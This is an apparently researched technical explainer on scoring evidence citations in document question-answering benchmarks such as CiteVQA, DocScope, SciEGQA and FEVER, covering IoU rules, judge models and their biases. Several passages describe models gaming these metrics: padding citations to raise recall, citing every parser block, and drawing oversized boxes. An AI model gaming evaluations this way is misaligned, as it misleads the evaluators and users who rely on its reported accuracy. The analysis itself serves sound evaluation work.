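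The two formulas agree in the ordinary case, where no cited boxes overlap each other and no annotated elements do either. By the proof above, matches are then one-to-one, apart from exact ties at 0.5, so the number of matched boxes equals the number of matched elements. The formulas differ mainly when a model cites nearly the same place several times, which could happen fairly often because the prompt requires a box after each piece of cited evidence.

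### What extra citations do

Recall depends only on the best box for each element, so an extra box can never lower it. A system could exploit this by citing every block that a layout parser finds. Liu and colleagues calculate that this would give 88.2% recall, the highest possible with those blocks, at a precision below 1%. The median document in the verified set has 388 blocks, so if it had three annotated elements, precision would be about 0.8%.

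A milder version of this appeared when Qwen3-VL-8B was trained to cite better evidence. The model quotes passages from the document, and a search program finds the parser block that best matches each quote. The training rewarded correct answers whose cited blocks were relevant and complete, according to a judge model. After training, the model cited more than twice as many blocks as before.

| Citations scored | Recall | Precision | F1 |
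|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 2.1 per answer | 39.9% | 37.6% | 32.2% |
| After training, 4.6 per answer | 51.2% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| After training, cut to the earlier number | 30.6% | 33.7% | 24.9% |

The last row uses only the trained model's first citations on each question, up to the number the untrained model gave. Recall dropped below its level before training. Keeping the citations whose quotes most closely matched their blocks gave almost the same result, 30.9%. The trained model found more of the evidence because it cited more places, and its individual citations were no more accurate. The test is a little harsh, since nobody had told the model to give its most important evidence first.

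This training raised recall by 11 points but lowered F1 by 3.5. Precision has the opposite weakness to recall, because a model can raise it by citing only the box it is most sure of. The scores are much easier to interpret together, preferably with the number of boxes per answer.

### Correct evidence outside the annotations

Precision counts every box outside the annotated evidence as an error. This is fair if the annotations include everything that supports the answer, but they often don't. In the survey report that gives the 92% figure four times, a box around a copy that the annotators didn't mark would count as an error, just like a box around an irrelevant photograph.

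The trained model's extra citations were probably often of this kind. On the 597 questions where it cited more blocks than before, the average relevance score from a separate judge rose from 52.3 to 60.1 out of 100. If most of the new blocks had been irrelevant, the score should have fallen. Part of the rise comes from newly found crucial evidence, so the rise doesn't show how many of the unmatched blocks were useful.

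*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule to score an internal assistant at Bloomberg, tested on about 500 real staff queries. Experts listed documents that were sufficient to answer each query, but not every valid source, which would be impractical when a company's documents keep changing. An answer counts as grounded if it cites at least one listed document, and the rule does not penalize other citations. The rule works on whole documents, but the same idea could apply to boxes.

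The EvidenT rule avoids penalising a system for finding a good source that the experts missed, but it doesn't discourage padding. A system that cited every document its search returned would pass whenever one of them was on the list. Kabra and colleagues also check for citations to documents that the search did not return, but padding with real search results would pass that check too. CiteVQA's precision catches padding but wrongly penalises some good evidence. Without a complete list of valid evidence, no score based only on matching can avoid both errors.

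### Other matching rules

For SciEGQA, Yu and colleagues pair cited boxes with reference boxes so that each box belongs to at most one pair. Software chooses the pairs on each page that give the highest total IoU. The score for the question is:

mean IoU = sum of the IoUs of all pairs / number of cited boxes or reference boxes, whichever is larger

Missing and extra boxes both lower the score because they count toward the denominator but not the numerator. The following cases are for a question with two reference boxes.

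| Cited boxes | SciEGQA mean IoU | CiteVQA recall | CiteVQA precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| The same two and two irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One, with an IoU of 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two, with IoUs of 0.45 each | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues also report the share of questions with a mean IoU of at least 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Their 0.5 threshold therefore applies to a whole question, while CiteVQA's applies to a single element. In the table, the model that found only one region passes at 0.5, while the model that found both regions but padded its answer fails.

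The choice of threshold can change which model scores higher. At 0.3, GPT-5.2 passes on 49.1% of the SciEGQA questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 47.5%. At 0.5, GPT-5.2 drops to 18.6% and Qwen3.5-27B to 29.4%. At 0.7, the figures are 4.8% and 19.9%. GPT-5.2 was about as good as Qwen3.5-27B at finding the approximate area but much worse at drawing a tight box. The models received only the pages with the evidence, so these figures don't measure how well they find the right page.

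In *Chain of Evidence*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule for screenshots of web pages and slides. A cited box matches if its IoU with the reference is at least 0.3, or if its centre lies inside the reference region. The model must also choose the correct screenshot from five candidates. Their trained model reached 80.4% on Wikipedia pages. This figure is not comparable with CiteVQA's recall, because CiteVQA requires a tighter box and the model has to search whole documents.

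Smaller-box coverage is looser still. It divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box:

coverage = area the two boxes share / area of the smaller box

This measure equals 1 whenever one box lies entirely inside the other, even if their sizes are very different. Here are the results for the 600 by 200 table, including one more box that is 110 units too low.

| Cited box | IoU | IoU at least 0.3, or centre inside | Smaller-box coverage |
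|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units too low | 0.60 | Match | 0.75 |
| 70 units too low | 0.48 | Match | 0.65 |
| 110 units too low | 0.29 | No match | 0.45 |
| One correct row | 0.10 | Match | 1 |
| The whole page | 0.12 | Match | 1 |

Both looser rules accept the correct row, which seems right for a reader who wants to check one figure. They also accept the whole page, but the *Chain of Evidence* rule does so only because this table covers the centre of the page. It would reject the whole page if the table were near the top.

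Ma and colleagues use coverage to sort failures in which the answer and page were both correct, rather than to award marks. If the best IoU is below 0.3 and the best coverage is below 0.5, they conclude that the model cited the wrong element. Otherwise they treat the box as an imprecise attempt at the right one. They describe boxes in the first group as sharing essentially no area with the crucial evidence. That is too strong, because the box that is 110 units too low covers 45% of the table and would still count as the wrong element. Some failures in that group may therefore be badly placed boxes around the right evidence.

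### The parser ceiling

A system that cites blocks from a layout parser can be no more accurate than the parser's block boundaries. If it always picked the best block, its recall would be 88.2%. This ceiling rises to 90.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.3 and to 95.2% at 0.1, so the threshold accounts for much of the shortfall from 100%.

In the verified set, 13.9% of the 1,034 crucial elements have no block with an IoU of 0.5 or more. (This doesn't add up to 100% with the 88.2% because the 88.2% is an average over questions.) The share is 10.3% for tables, 14.0% for text and 25.4% for figures. Low recall on figures is therefore partly due to block boundaries that don't match those of the crucial elements.

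Liu and colleagues report that 95.6% of the unreachable elements lie wholly inside some block, so the parser had nearly always found them. An element could lie inside a block without matching it if, for instance, the parser put two paragraphs into one block and CiteVQA's annotation covered only the shorter one. Only about 6 of the 1,034 elements are neither matched by a block nor contained in one. If containment counted as a match, more than 99% of the elements would be reachable, but a box around the whole page would then match everything on it.

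The ceiling does not apply to a model that writes its own coordinates. Such a model could in principle reach 100%, but it would have to guess boundaries set by a parser whose output it isn't given. Even a system that identified the evidence perfectly might lose about 12 points to mismatched boundaries. That loss matters when comparing models near the top, but it is too small to explain a recall of 10% or 30%.

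### Overlap and usefulness

Yu and colleagues tested whether better overlap makes a citation more useful. They cropped the regions each model cited and had one fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer the questions from the crops. It answered 77.0% correctly when given the reference regions.

| Model that drew the boxes | Mean IoU | Questions with a mean IoU of at least 0.5 | Correct answers from the crops |
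|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 7.2% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.6% | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.5% | 18.6% | 46.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, trained on SciEGQA data | 37.2% | 27.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 38.9% | 33.0% | 50.2% |

Large differences in overlap go with large differences in how useful the crops are to a reader, but small differences are less informative. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B have almost identical overlap scores, yet answer accuracy was 5 points higher with the crops from Qwen3-VL-32B. The model with the highest overlap did not produce the most useful crops.

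One likely reason is that IoU penalizes boxes that are too big and too small alike. A box that encloses a whole table and has twice its area has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that contains exactly half of the table and nothing else. The first box shows every row, but the second may cut off the row that the answer depends on.

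## How a model judges whether the evidence supports the answer

An overlap score measures how well a cited box matches the region the annotators marked, not whether the contents of the box support the answer. It can reject a box around a second copy of the evidence that the annotators didn't mark, and accept a box that cuts off the row the answer needs. The score also doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so a model that boxes the right table but misreads it gets full recall even though the evidence contradicts its answer.

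Judging support requires reading the crop and comparing it with the answer. Benchmarks usually have a language model do this, and its scores can be very different from overlap scores. On CiteVQA, GPT-5.2's boxes match 18.2% of the crucial evidence, but the judge gives its citations an average of 56.6 out of 100 for relevance.

### Entailment in text

Researchers first worked out how to judge support for plain text. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]." Human annotators decide whether it does. A false statement can pass if the source contains the same falsehood.

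ALCE, the 2023 benchmark for citations in text, replaced the annotators with a natural language inference model. Such a model decides whether one text entails another, meaning that a reader of the first could conclude the second. ALCE has two citation scores:

citation recall = statements that their cited passages, taken together, entail / all statements

citation precision = citations that help to support a statement / all citations

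A citation gets no credit for precision if its statement is unsupported. It also gets none if the cited passage doesn't entail the statement by itself and the other cited passages together do.

An example statement is "Revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million". Passage A gives the first figure, B and B2 each give the second, C is about staffing, and D and D2 each give both.

| Passages cited | Citation recall | Citation precision |
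|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2/2 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2/3 |
| A | 0 | 0/1 |
| D and D2 | 1 | 2/2 |
| A, B and B2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last row shows a flaw. The statement needs either B or B2, but neither gets credit because each can be removed as long as the other remains. CiteVQA's masking trial has the same flaw. ALCE does better with D and D2, counting both because each is enough by itself.

Neither score needs reference evidence, so a model isn't penalized for citing a copy of the evidence that annotators missed. But the inference model takes only text as input, and a crop of a chart may contain very little text.

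The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations, uses three grades for its track on answers with citations: full support, partial support and no support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human grades with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 45 submissions and 36 topics. The grades matched 56% of the time when people graded from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's grades. Some of that increase may come from people leaving doubtful grades unchanged. When another person independently graded a sample of the disagreements, the new grades were closer to GPT-4o's than to the first person's, so the disagreements were not all errors by GPT-4o.

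### What CiteVQA's relevance judge receives

The judge for CiteVQA is Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which also screened the benchmark's questions. It receives the question, the reference answer, and the tested model's answer with crops of the cited regions placed in the text. It doesn't receive the reference boxes or the rest of the document. Ma and colleagues ask it to consider four things:

| Criterion | What the judge checks |
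|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether the crop contains the data or descriptions in the answer |
| Sufficiency | Whether the crop is enough for the conclusion, or is out of context |
| Localisation accuracy | Whether the crop covers the source precisely, without irrelevant material |
| Alignment | Whether the crop exactly matches the text that cites it |

It then gives one grade to the whole response, however many crops there are.

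| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The crops are irrelevant |
| 1 | Vaguely related concepts, no specific data |
| 2 | Part of the key data, or serious quality problems |
| 3 | Most of the evidence, with flaws such as extra content or slight misalignment |
| 4 | The core evidence, with minor flaws |
| 5 | Flawless evidence in an exact box |

Two of this scale's criteria, truthfulness and sufficiency, measure support, but the other two largely measure how well the model drew the box. A grade of 3 could therefore mean that the crop lacks a necessary figure, or that it contains every necessary figure along with half of the next paragraph. The first fault is much worse for a reader checking the answer.

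CiteVQA's pass mark for relevance is 4, but under the judge's prompt most good answers should score 3 to 4. A crop that is slightly off-centre or includes a little extra content should also get 3 or 4, and the judge should choose the lower grade when unsure between two. Such a crop can therefore fail even if it fully supports the answer.

In practice the judge was less strict than its instructions. The prompt describes a grade of 5 as "extremely rare", but Gemini-3.1-Pro's responses received an average relevance grade of 4.18. Assuming whole-number grades, at least 18% of the responses must have received a 5, because the average could be at most 4 without any 5s.

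Another difficulty is that the judge's task is to grade whether the crops support the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a model wrongly reports last year's revenue and cites last year's column, the crop supports its answer. The judge might lower the grade after seeing the reference answer, but the prompt doesn't require this. The response would still fail the joint score because the answer is wrong, but its relevance grade could raise the model's average. Average relevance therefore doesn't quite measure whether a model finds the right evidence.

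Separate grades would avoid some of this confusion. For training, Liu and colleagues use a judge that grades the crops separately for relevance and coverage, both against the reference answer. Relevance is high if a crop contains the fact behind the reference answer. Coverage is high if the crops together contain everything the answer needs, and a loosely drawn box does not lower it. In *Beyond Text*, Jang and Kong (2026) describe a benchmark for answers that include figures and tables from documents. Its judge gives separate grades from 1 to 5 for how useful a visual is, where it appears in the answer, and how faithfully the answer explains it. Before further training, one model scored 4.24 for position but only 3.44 for faithfulness, a difference that a single grade would hide.

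### Passes with almost no overlap

A correct answer passes CiteVQA's joint score if its relevance grade is at least 4 or its localisation recall is at least 0.6. For models that rarely draw an accurate box, nearly every pass therefore depends on the judge's relevance grade.

Qwen3.5-9B is an extreme case. On the 487 questions that come with several documents, only one of which contains the evidence, its average recall was 0.3%, but 17.7% of its responses passed. An average that low means at most 0.5% of the questions can have a recall of 0.6 or more, so the judge must account for at least 17.2 of the 17.7 percentage points.

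The model usually missed the right pages, so poorly drawn boxes alone don't explain this. Its average page recall on these questions was only 6.2%. Even if every response that found a page with crucial evidence found just one of two, only 12.4% of responses cited any such page. Some responses apparently passed without citing any of those pages.

Some responses may have cited good copies of the evidence elsewhere, since Ma and colleagues chose documents on related subjects. The judge may also have sometimes given high grades to responses with no crops. The prompt has no rule for this case, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B produced a readable box in only 63.3% of its responses to single-document questions. Anyone with the saved responses could check by counting how many passing responses had no box.

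### Marking the answer

The same judge scores the answer using a second prompt. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but no crops this time. An answer gets a 2 if it lacks key information or has obvious errors, a 3 if it has the core facts but is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 4 if it covers all the key points. To get a 5, it must also not be much longer than the reference answer. The language of the answer doesn't affect the score.

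The judge is not allowed to use outside knowledge and gives no credit for extra details. This keeps the marking tied to the reference answer, but the judge can miss a false extra detail if the reference answer doesn't mention the subject. A correct response would also lose marks if the reference answer were wrong.

Matching the answers character by character would be much worse than using a judge. Liu and colleagues tried a standard measure that counts the character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer, and gives 0 to any answer that is less than half similar. Half of CiteVQA's English reference answers are at least 264 characters long, so two correct answers rarely share enough wording. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.0 out of 100 on this measure and 91.8 from a judge.

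Short answers are easier to mark. For DocScope, Feng and colleagues compared judges with human verdicts on 150 answers. Qwen3.6-Plus, the judge they adopted, agreed with the human verdict 97.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for an older method that extracts a short final answer and applies rules for numbers, text and lists. But DocScope's reference answers average only 5.3 tokens, so this agreement may not hold for CiteVQA's paragraph-long answers.

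### Comparing averages with human experts

Ma and colleagues checked their judge against human experts on 200 random samples. They also tried Gemini-3-Flash as a judge. These are the average grades for the responses of two tested models:

| Responses and score | Human experts | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Gemini-3-Flash | Friedman p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, relevance | 2.92 | 3.08 | 2.87 | 0.16 |
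| GPT-5.4, answer | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.51 | 0.14 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, relevance | 4.03 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 0.53 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, answer | 4.59 | 4.57 | 4.67 | 0.21 |

The Friedman test ranks the three judges' grades for each response and checks whether one judge tends to grade higher than the others. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if no judge had such a tendency. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

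This is fair evidence that the judge grades about as strictly as the experts on average. All three also place Gemini-3.1-Pro more than a full grade above GPT-5.4 for relevance. But a non-significant result can't prove there is no difference, and the judge and the experts could have identical averages while passing different responses.

In a hypothetical set of 200 responses, a human and a judge each give every response a 3 or a 4, where 4 is the pass mark. Each passes exactly 100 responses.

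| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human and judge both pass the response | 90 | 50 |
| Only the human passes it | 10 | 50 |
| Only the judge passes it | 10 | 50 |
| Human and judge both fail it | 90 | 50 |
| Average grade from the human / the judge | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Same verdict | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.8 | 0 |

Judge B agrees with the human no more often than a coin flip would. Its average score still matches the human's, and a Friedman test would not detect the disagreement, because the judge grades above the human exactly as often as below.

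Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed share of matching verdicts and c is the share expected by chance:

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is 0.5, so Judge A's kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A table like this one for CiteVQA's 200 samples, split at a grade of 4, would show how far to trust individual passes. Ma and colleagues report only averages and p-values, but they could produce it from their existing grades.

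The percentage of agreement with humans is useful, but it can overstate how good a judge is. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, a benchmark of questions about Chinese essays, report that their judge agreed with humans 91.2% of the time on whether a system had found a required piece of evidence, and 88.4% of the time on whether a retrieved passage supported the answer. However, at most about 20% of retrieved passages counted as supporting across the systems they tested. If the validation sample was similar, a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with humans about 80% of the time or more on that second question.

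### A judge that is also a contestant

CiteVQA uses Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B to grade the outputs of 20 models, including Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B itself and nine other Qwen models.

Model judges may favour their own outputs. All the judges in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that read images, did so whether or not they had a reference to mark against. Among its Qwen-based models, nine of 12 pairings of one model judging another showed a preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency in medicine. Its Qwen judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, although those answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so leaving names out of the prompt gives little protection.

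A model may grade its own responses highly because they are good, so high grades alone don't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's grades for its own responses with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. CiteVQA's expert study could have allowed the same comparison, but it covered only responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, so it can't show whether the Qwen judge favours Qwen responses.

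The direction of the bias also varies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 2.78 percentage points harsher on its own family than other judges were. In *UDA* (2025), which used one common set of questions, the bias ranged from −38% to +90%. A correction from any of these studies therefore couldn't simply be applied to CiteVQA.

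Any bias is probably too small to change CiteVQA's main result. Even when grading its own answers, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored only 22.5 on the joint metric, against 76.0 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Its rank as the best open model is less certain, because Google's Gemma-4-31B is only 2.3 points behind and has slightly higher localisation recall (11.6% against 11.3%), which is measured without a judge.

DocScope has a similar problem. GPT-5.5 grades the regions, and GPT-5.4 has the best region score. Qwen3.6-Plus grades the facts and answers and is also one of the tested models, although it ranked only fifth for answers. Each benchmark may have its own bias, so GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on DocScope is weaker evidence about Gemini's advantage on CiteVQA than it first seems.

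### Covered, imprecise or not covered

DocScope's region judge has a narrower task than CiteVQA's. It receives a whole page with the reference regions outlined in green and the model's boxes in red. It labels each reference region "covered" if the red boxes together contain effectively all of the evidence, "imprecise" if they overlap it but miss a substantial part, and "not covered" if there is no meaningful overlap. The strict score counts only covered regions, and the lenient score also counts imprecise ones.

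The judge reads the page, so it can take account of meaning, which IoU can't. If the reference is one row of a table and the model boxes the whole table, the judge counts the row as covered. A box that leaves out a blank margin can also pass. But the judge looks only for the marked region, so an identical copy of its content elsewhere on the page doesn't count. The labels therefore measure location, with some allowance for meaning, and don't directly measure whether the evidence supports the answer.

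Drawing an oversized box carries almost no penalty. Under the prompt, the judge gives credit however large or loose the prediction is, except when a box encloses a whole list and the evidence is a single item. Precision doesn't penalize size either. For each page, it is the number of regions found, capped at the number of boxes drawn, divided by the number of boxes drawn. Suppose a page has two reference regions, both tables, and a model draws one box around the entire page. The box covers both regions, so recall is 2/2 and precision is min(2, 1)/1 = 1. The model gets a perfect score even though its box identifies only the page.

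In a similar case from DocScope's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the whole document and drew two large boxes over a table, which happened to contain the required row. Given only the relevant pages, it drew a small box around a single row, but chose the wrong one. The required region was covered in the first response but not in the second, although neither response clearly identified the row.

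Feng and colleagues validated the labels item by item, comparing four possible judges with the majority label from human annotators on 190 regions. They also used Kendall's tau-b to test whether overlap measures could replace the judges. This statistic compares two orderings of the same items and is 1 when they agree perfectly. A positive number in the last column means the judge followed the human labels more closely than IoU did.

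| Judge | Same label as the human majority | Kappa | Tau-b minus that of IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 0.631 | −0.105 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.2% | 0.731 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 87.9% | 0.791 | +0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 0.821 | +0.057 |

GPT-5.5 gave about 20 of the 190 regions a different label from the human majority, and GPT-5.4 about 43. Feng and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 because it did best on these same regions, so its agreement on new ones may be a little lower.

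The geometric rules agreed well with the human labels. Besides IoU, Feng and colleagues tried smaller-box coverage and the share of the reference region inside the model's boxes, and these two had a tau-b of about 0.83 to 0.86 with the labels. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus beat all three rules by margins unlikely to be due to chance, Claude Opus 4.7 roughly matched the rules, and GPT-5.4 did worse. Replacing a formula with a language model therefore helps only if the model is good enough, and even then the improvement is modest.

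The annotators labelled how well one set of boxes covered another, which is what the formulas calculate, so this result does not show that overlap is a good measure of support. Tau-b also uses the full range of overlap values, whereas a benchmark with a fixed threshold of 0.5 discards much of that information.

Agreement depends heavily on what people and judges have to decide. The table below sets DocScope's three judging tasks side by side.

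| Task | Agreement among humans (Krippendorff's alpha) | Chosen judge against humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer match the reference? | 0.89 | 0.946 |
| Does the response state the required fact? | 0.61 | 0.827 |
| Do the boxes cover the region? | 0.53 | 0.821 |

The judge for facts reached a higher kappa, 0.880, when it received the facts one at a time, but Feng and colleagues accepted the lower figure to save money. The judges' agreement looks higher than the humans' partly because the comparison uses the majority label, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. People disagreed about regions often enough that even a perfect judge would have no reliable standard to match.

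### The same model under two setups

Liu and colleagues reran five of CiteVQA's models with the original prompts. They used Gemini-3.5-Flash as the judge, kept only the 719 single-document questions they could verify, and had each model always choose its most probable next token. In the original run, Ma and colleagues used all 987 single-document questions and a temperature of 1.0, which lets chance affect the wording. Each cell below gives the original result first.

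| Model | Localisation recall (%) | Relevance (out of 100) | Strict Attributed Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.8 → 0.3 | 17.6 → 15.0 | 8.8 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 5.6 → 1.3 | 15.4 → 15.7 | 8.9 → 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5 → 4.0 | 11.7 → 21.1 | 8.1 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.0 → 8.1 | 25.0 → 29.1 | 17.1 → 16.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 10.9 → 7.8 | 31.0 → 33.0 | 16.4 → 9.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than four fifths of its joint score, while its average relevance hardly changed. This is possible because only grades of 4 and 5 count as passes. If 7.4% of its responses had dropped from 4 to 3, its average relevance would have fallen by only 1.5 points out of 100, but its joint score could have fallen by 7.4 points. Gemma-4-31B's average relevance rose while its joint score fell. Qwen3.5-9B rose from last to second among these five models.

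The smaller question set probably didn't cause Qwen3-VL-8B's drop. Its original score amounts to about 87 passes, and its new score to about 10. If the smaller set alone explained the drop, about 77 of the original passes would have to be among the 268 discarded questions, which would mean a pass rate of 29% on those questions and 1.4% on the rest.

The change of judge is a likelier cause, but not the only one, because recall also fell and recall doesn't depend on the judge. The replication limited Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to 1,536 tokens of output, compared with 4,096 in the original, so some long responses may have ended before their last citation. The other three models kept the original limit. Liu and colleagues also showed the judge at most six crops per response and left out questions for which it returned no readable grade, which happened in 240 of 9,347 relevance judgments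 across all their experiments.

Liu and colleagues warn against comparing their absolute scores with the published ones. Grading one saved set of responses with both judges would separate the judge's effect from other causes of the score differences. Until someone does this, a gap of a few points between two models from different studies is very weak evidence that one is better, even when both studies report Strict Attributed Accuracy on CiteVQA.

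## Joining answer and evidence in one pass/fail score

Separate averages for answers and citations don't show how often both are right on the same question. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and cites the right evidence for 50, it could have both right on anywhere from 20 to 50 questions. A joint metric scores each question's answer and evidence together, so it counts these questions directly. Document benchmarks adopted such metrics only recently, but researchers in fact-checking and video have used them for years.

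### Earlier joint scores

In FEVER, which Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, a system labels claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. For the first two labels, it must also return the sentences that justify the label. A claim counts towards the FEVER score only if the label is right and the returned sentences include a complete set of evidence. An undecidable claim needs only the right label. The best system in the original paper labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its FEVER score was 31.87%.

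Annotators could record several complete sets of evidence for one claim, and a system needs to cite only one complete set. If a fact appears in two places, the system can cite either, provided annotators recorded both. The score doesn't penalize irrelevant sentences, but the official scorer counts only the first five cited sentences, which limits padding.

HotpotQA, by Yang and colleagues (2018), is harsher. Its questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, and annotators marked one set of supporting sentences for each question. Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer matches the reference, apart from details such as capital letters, and the cited sentences are exactly the marked ones. One extra sentence brings it down to 0. HotpotQA also has a joint F1, which gives partial credit:

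joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Precision and recall for answers count shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris", and a model answers "Paris, France" and cites both required sentences plus one other. Precision is 1/2 for the answer and 2/3 for the evidence, and recall is 1 for both. Multiplying the answer and evidence values gives a joint precision of 1/3 and a joint recall of 1, so joint F1 is 0.5. The separate F1 scores are 0.67 for the answer and 0.80 for the evidence.

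KILT, by Petroni and colleagues (2021), links 11 existing datasets to one copy of Wikipedia. A system ranks the pages it relies on. If the annotated evidence is two pages, the answer scores zero unless those are the system's top two. Pages further down the ranking don't affect the score. KILT also accepts any one of several annotated sets, but it checks only pages, so a system can pass without identifying the right sentence.

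Wang and colleagues applied the idea to images in *On the General Value of Evidence, and Bilingual Scene-Text Visual Question Answering* (2020). The questions are about text in photographs, such as shop signs. A model must draw a box around its evidence, and its answer earns credit only if the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box is high enough.

In video, the evidence is a stretch of time. Lei and colleagues (2020) introduced answer-span accuracy with TVQA+, a set of multiple-choice questions about television clips. A response passes if its chosen option is correct and its time span has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated span. For NExT-GQA, Xiao and colleagues (2024) replaced IoU with intersection over prediction, the share of the predicted span that lies inside the annotated one. Their joint score, Acc@GQA, requires the correct option and an intersection over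 prediction of at least 0.5.

Suppose the evidence runs from second 10 to second 20, and a model cites seconds 12 to 14. The IoU is 2/10 = 0.2, which fails under TVQA+. Intersection over prediction is 2/2 = 1, which passes under NExT-GQA. If the predicted span contains the whole annotated span, the two measures are equal, so NExT-GQA is more lenient only for spans that omit part of the evidence. NExT-GQA's rule, applied to documents, would accept a citation of a single correct row of a table.

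| Score | What the system cites | When the evidence passes |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER score | Sentences | The first five include a complete annotated set |
| HotpotQA joint exact match | Sentences | They are exactly the annotated set |
| KILT scores | Wikipedia pages | The top-ranked pages are a complete annotated set |
| Wang and colleagues | A box in a photograph | It overlaps the annotated box sufficiently |
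| TVQA+ answer-span accuracy | A stretch of video | Its IoU with the annotated stretch is at least 0.5 |
| NExT-GQA Acc@GQA | A stretch of video | At least half of it lies inside the annotated stretch |

All six compare the evidence with annotations, so good evidence that the annotators missed always fails. Ma and colleagues reviewed eight earlier document benchmarks and found none that scored the answer and a cited region together for each question. Their metric for CiteVQA does this, and it can also accept good evidence outside the annotations.

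### The two routes in Strict Attributed Accuracy

Strict Attributed Accuracy, or SAA, is 1 for a response that meets the following condition and 0 for any other:

Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6)

A response passes only if its answer passes and its evidence passes on either the judge's relevance grade or localisation recall. Ma and colleagues call the relevance grade a safety net for citations that support the answer but lie outside the crucial evidence.

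A recall threshold of 60% sounds lenient, but elements come in whole numbers.

| Crucial elements | Matches needed | Recall with that many | Recall with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When a question has one or two crucial elements, a model must match all of them to reach the 0.6 threshold. This applies to at least 86% of the 719 questions that Liu and colleagues verified. Of those questions, 505 have one crucial element. The other 214 have at least two each and 529 in total, so at most 101 of them can have three or more.

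With three or more crucial elements, a response can pass by recall while missing one, for example by matching two of three. This is odd because an element counts as crucial in the masking trial only if a strong model can't answer without it. By the benchmark's own definition, then, the response has left out something the answer needs.

Although its recall of 0.5 was too low, Gemini-2.5-Pro's response to the niobium dioxide question passed on relevance because the judge graded its evidence 4. The last two rows below are invented to show the remaining cases.

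| Response | Ans | Rel | Rec | SAA | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro on the contract | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro on niobium dioxide | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Relevance only |
| GPT-5.4 on the contract | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Right table among many irrelevant boxes | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Recall only |
| Incomplete answer, perfect evidence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Answer fails |

Because a model can pass on either overlap or the judge's rating, a flaw in one test need not make it fail. The judge can accept a copy of the evidence that the annotators missed, and overlap can count a slightly loose crop that the judge rates too strictly. But a model also needs to pass only the test that is easier for it. Extra boxes never lower recall, so a correct answer with enough boxes would pass however poorly the judge rated them. CiteVQA's limit of 4,096 output tokens restricts this somewhat.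 If each box takes about 30 tokens, a model can write at most about 136 boxes, while the median verified document has 388 layout blocks. The limit would not apply to software that adds boxes after the model has finished.

### How many passes depend on the judge

Ma and colleagues don't report how many responses passed by each route, but the limit worked out earlier for Qwen3.5-9B applies to any model. If a model's mean recall is r, then:

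share of responses that can pass by recall ≤ r / 0.6

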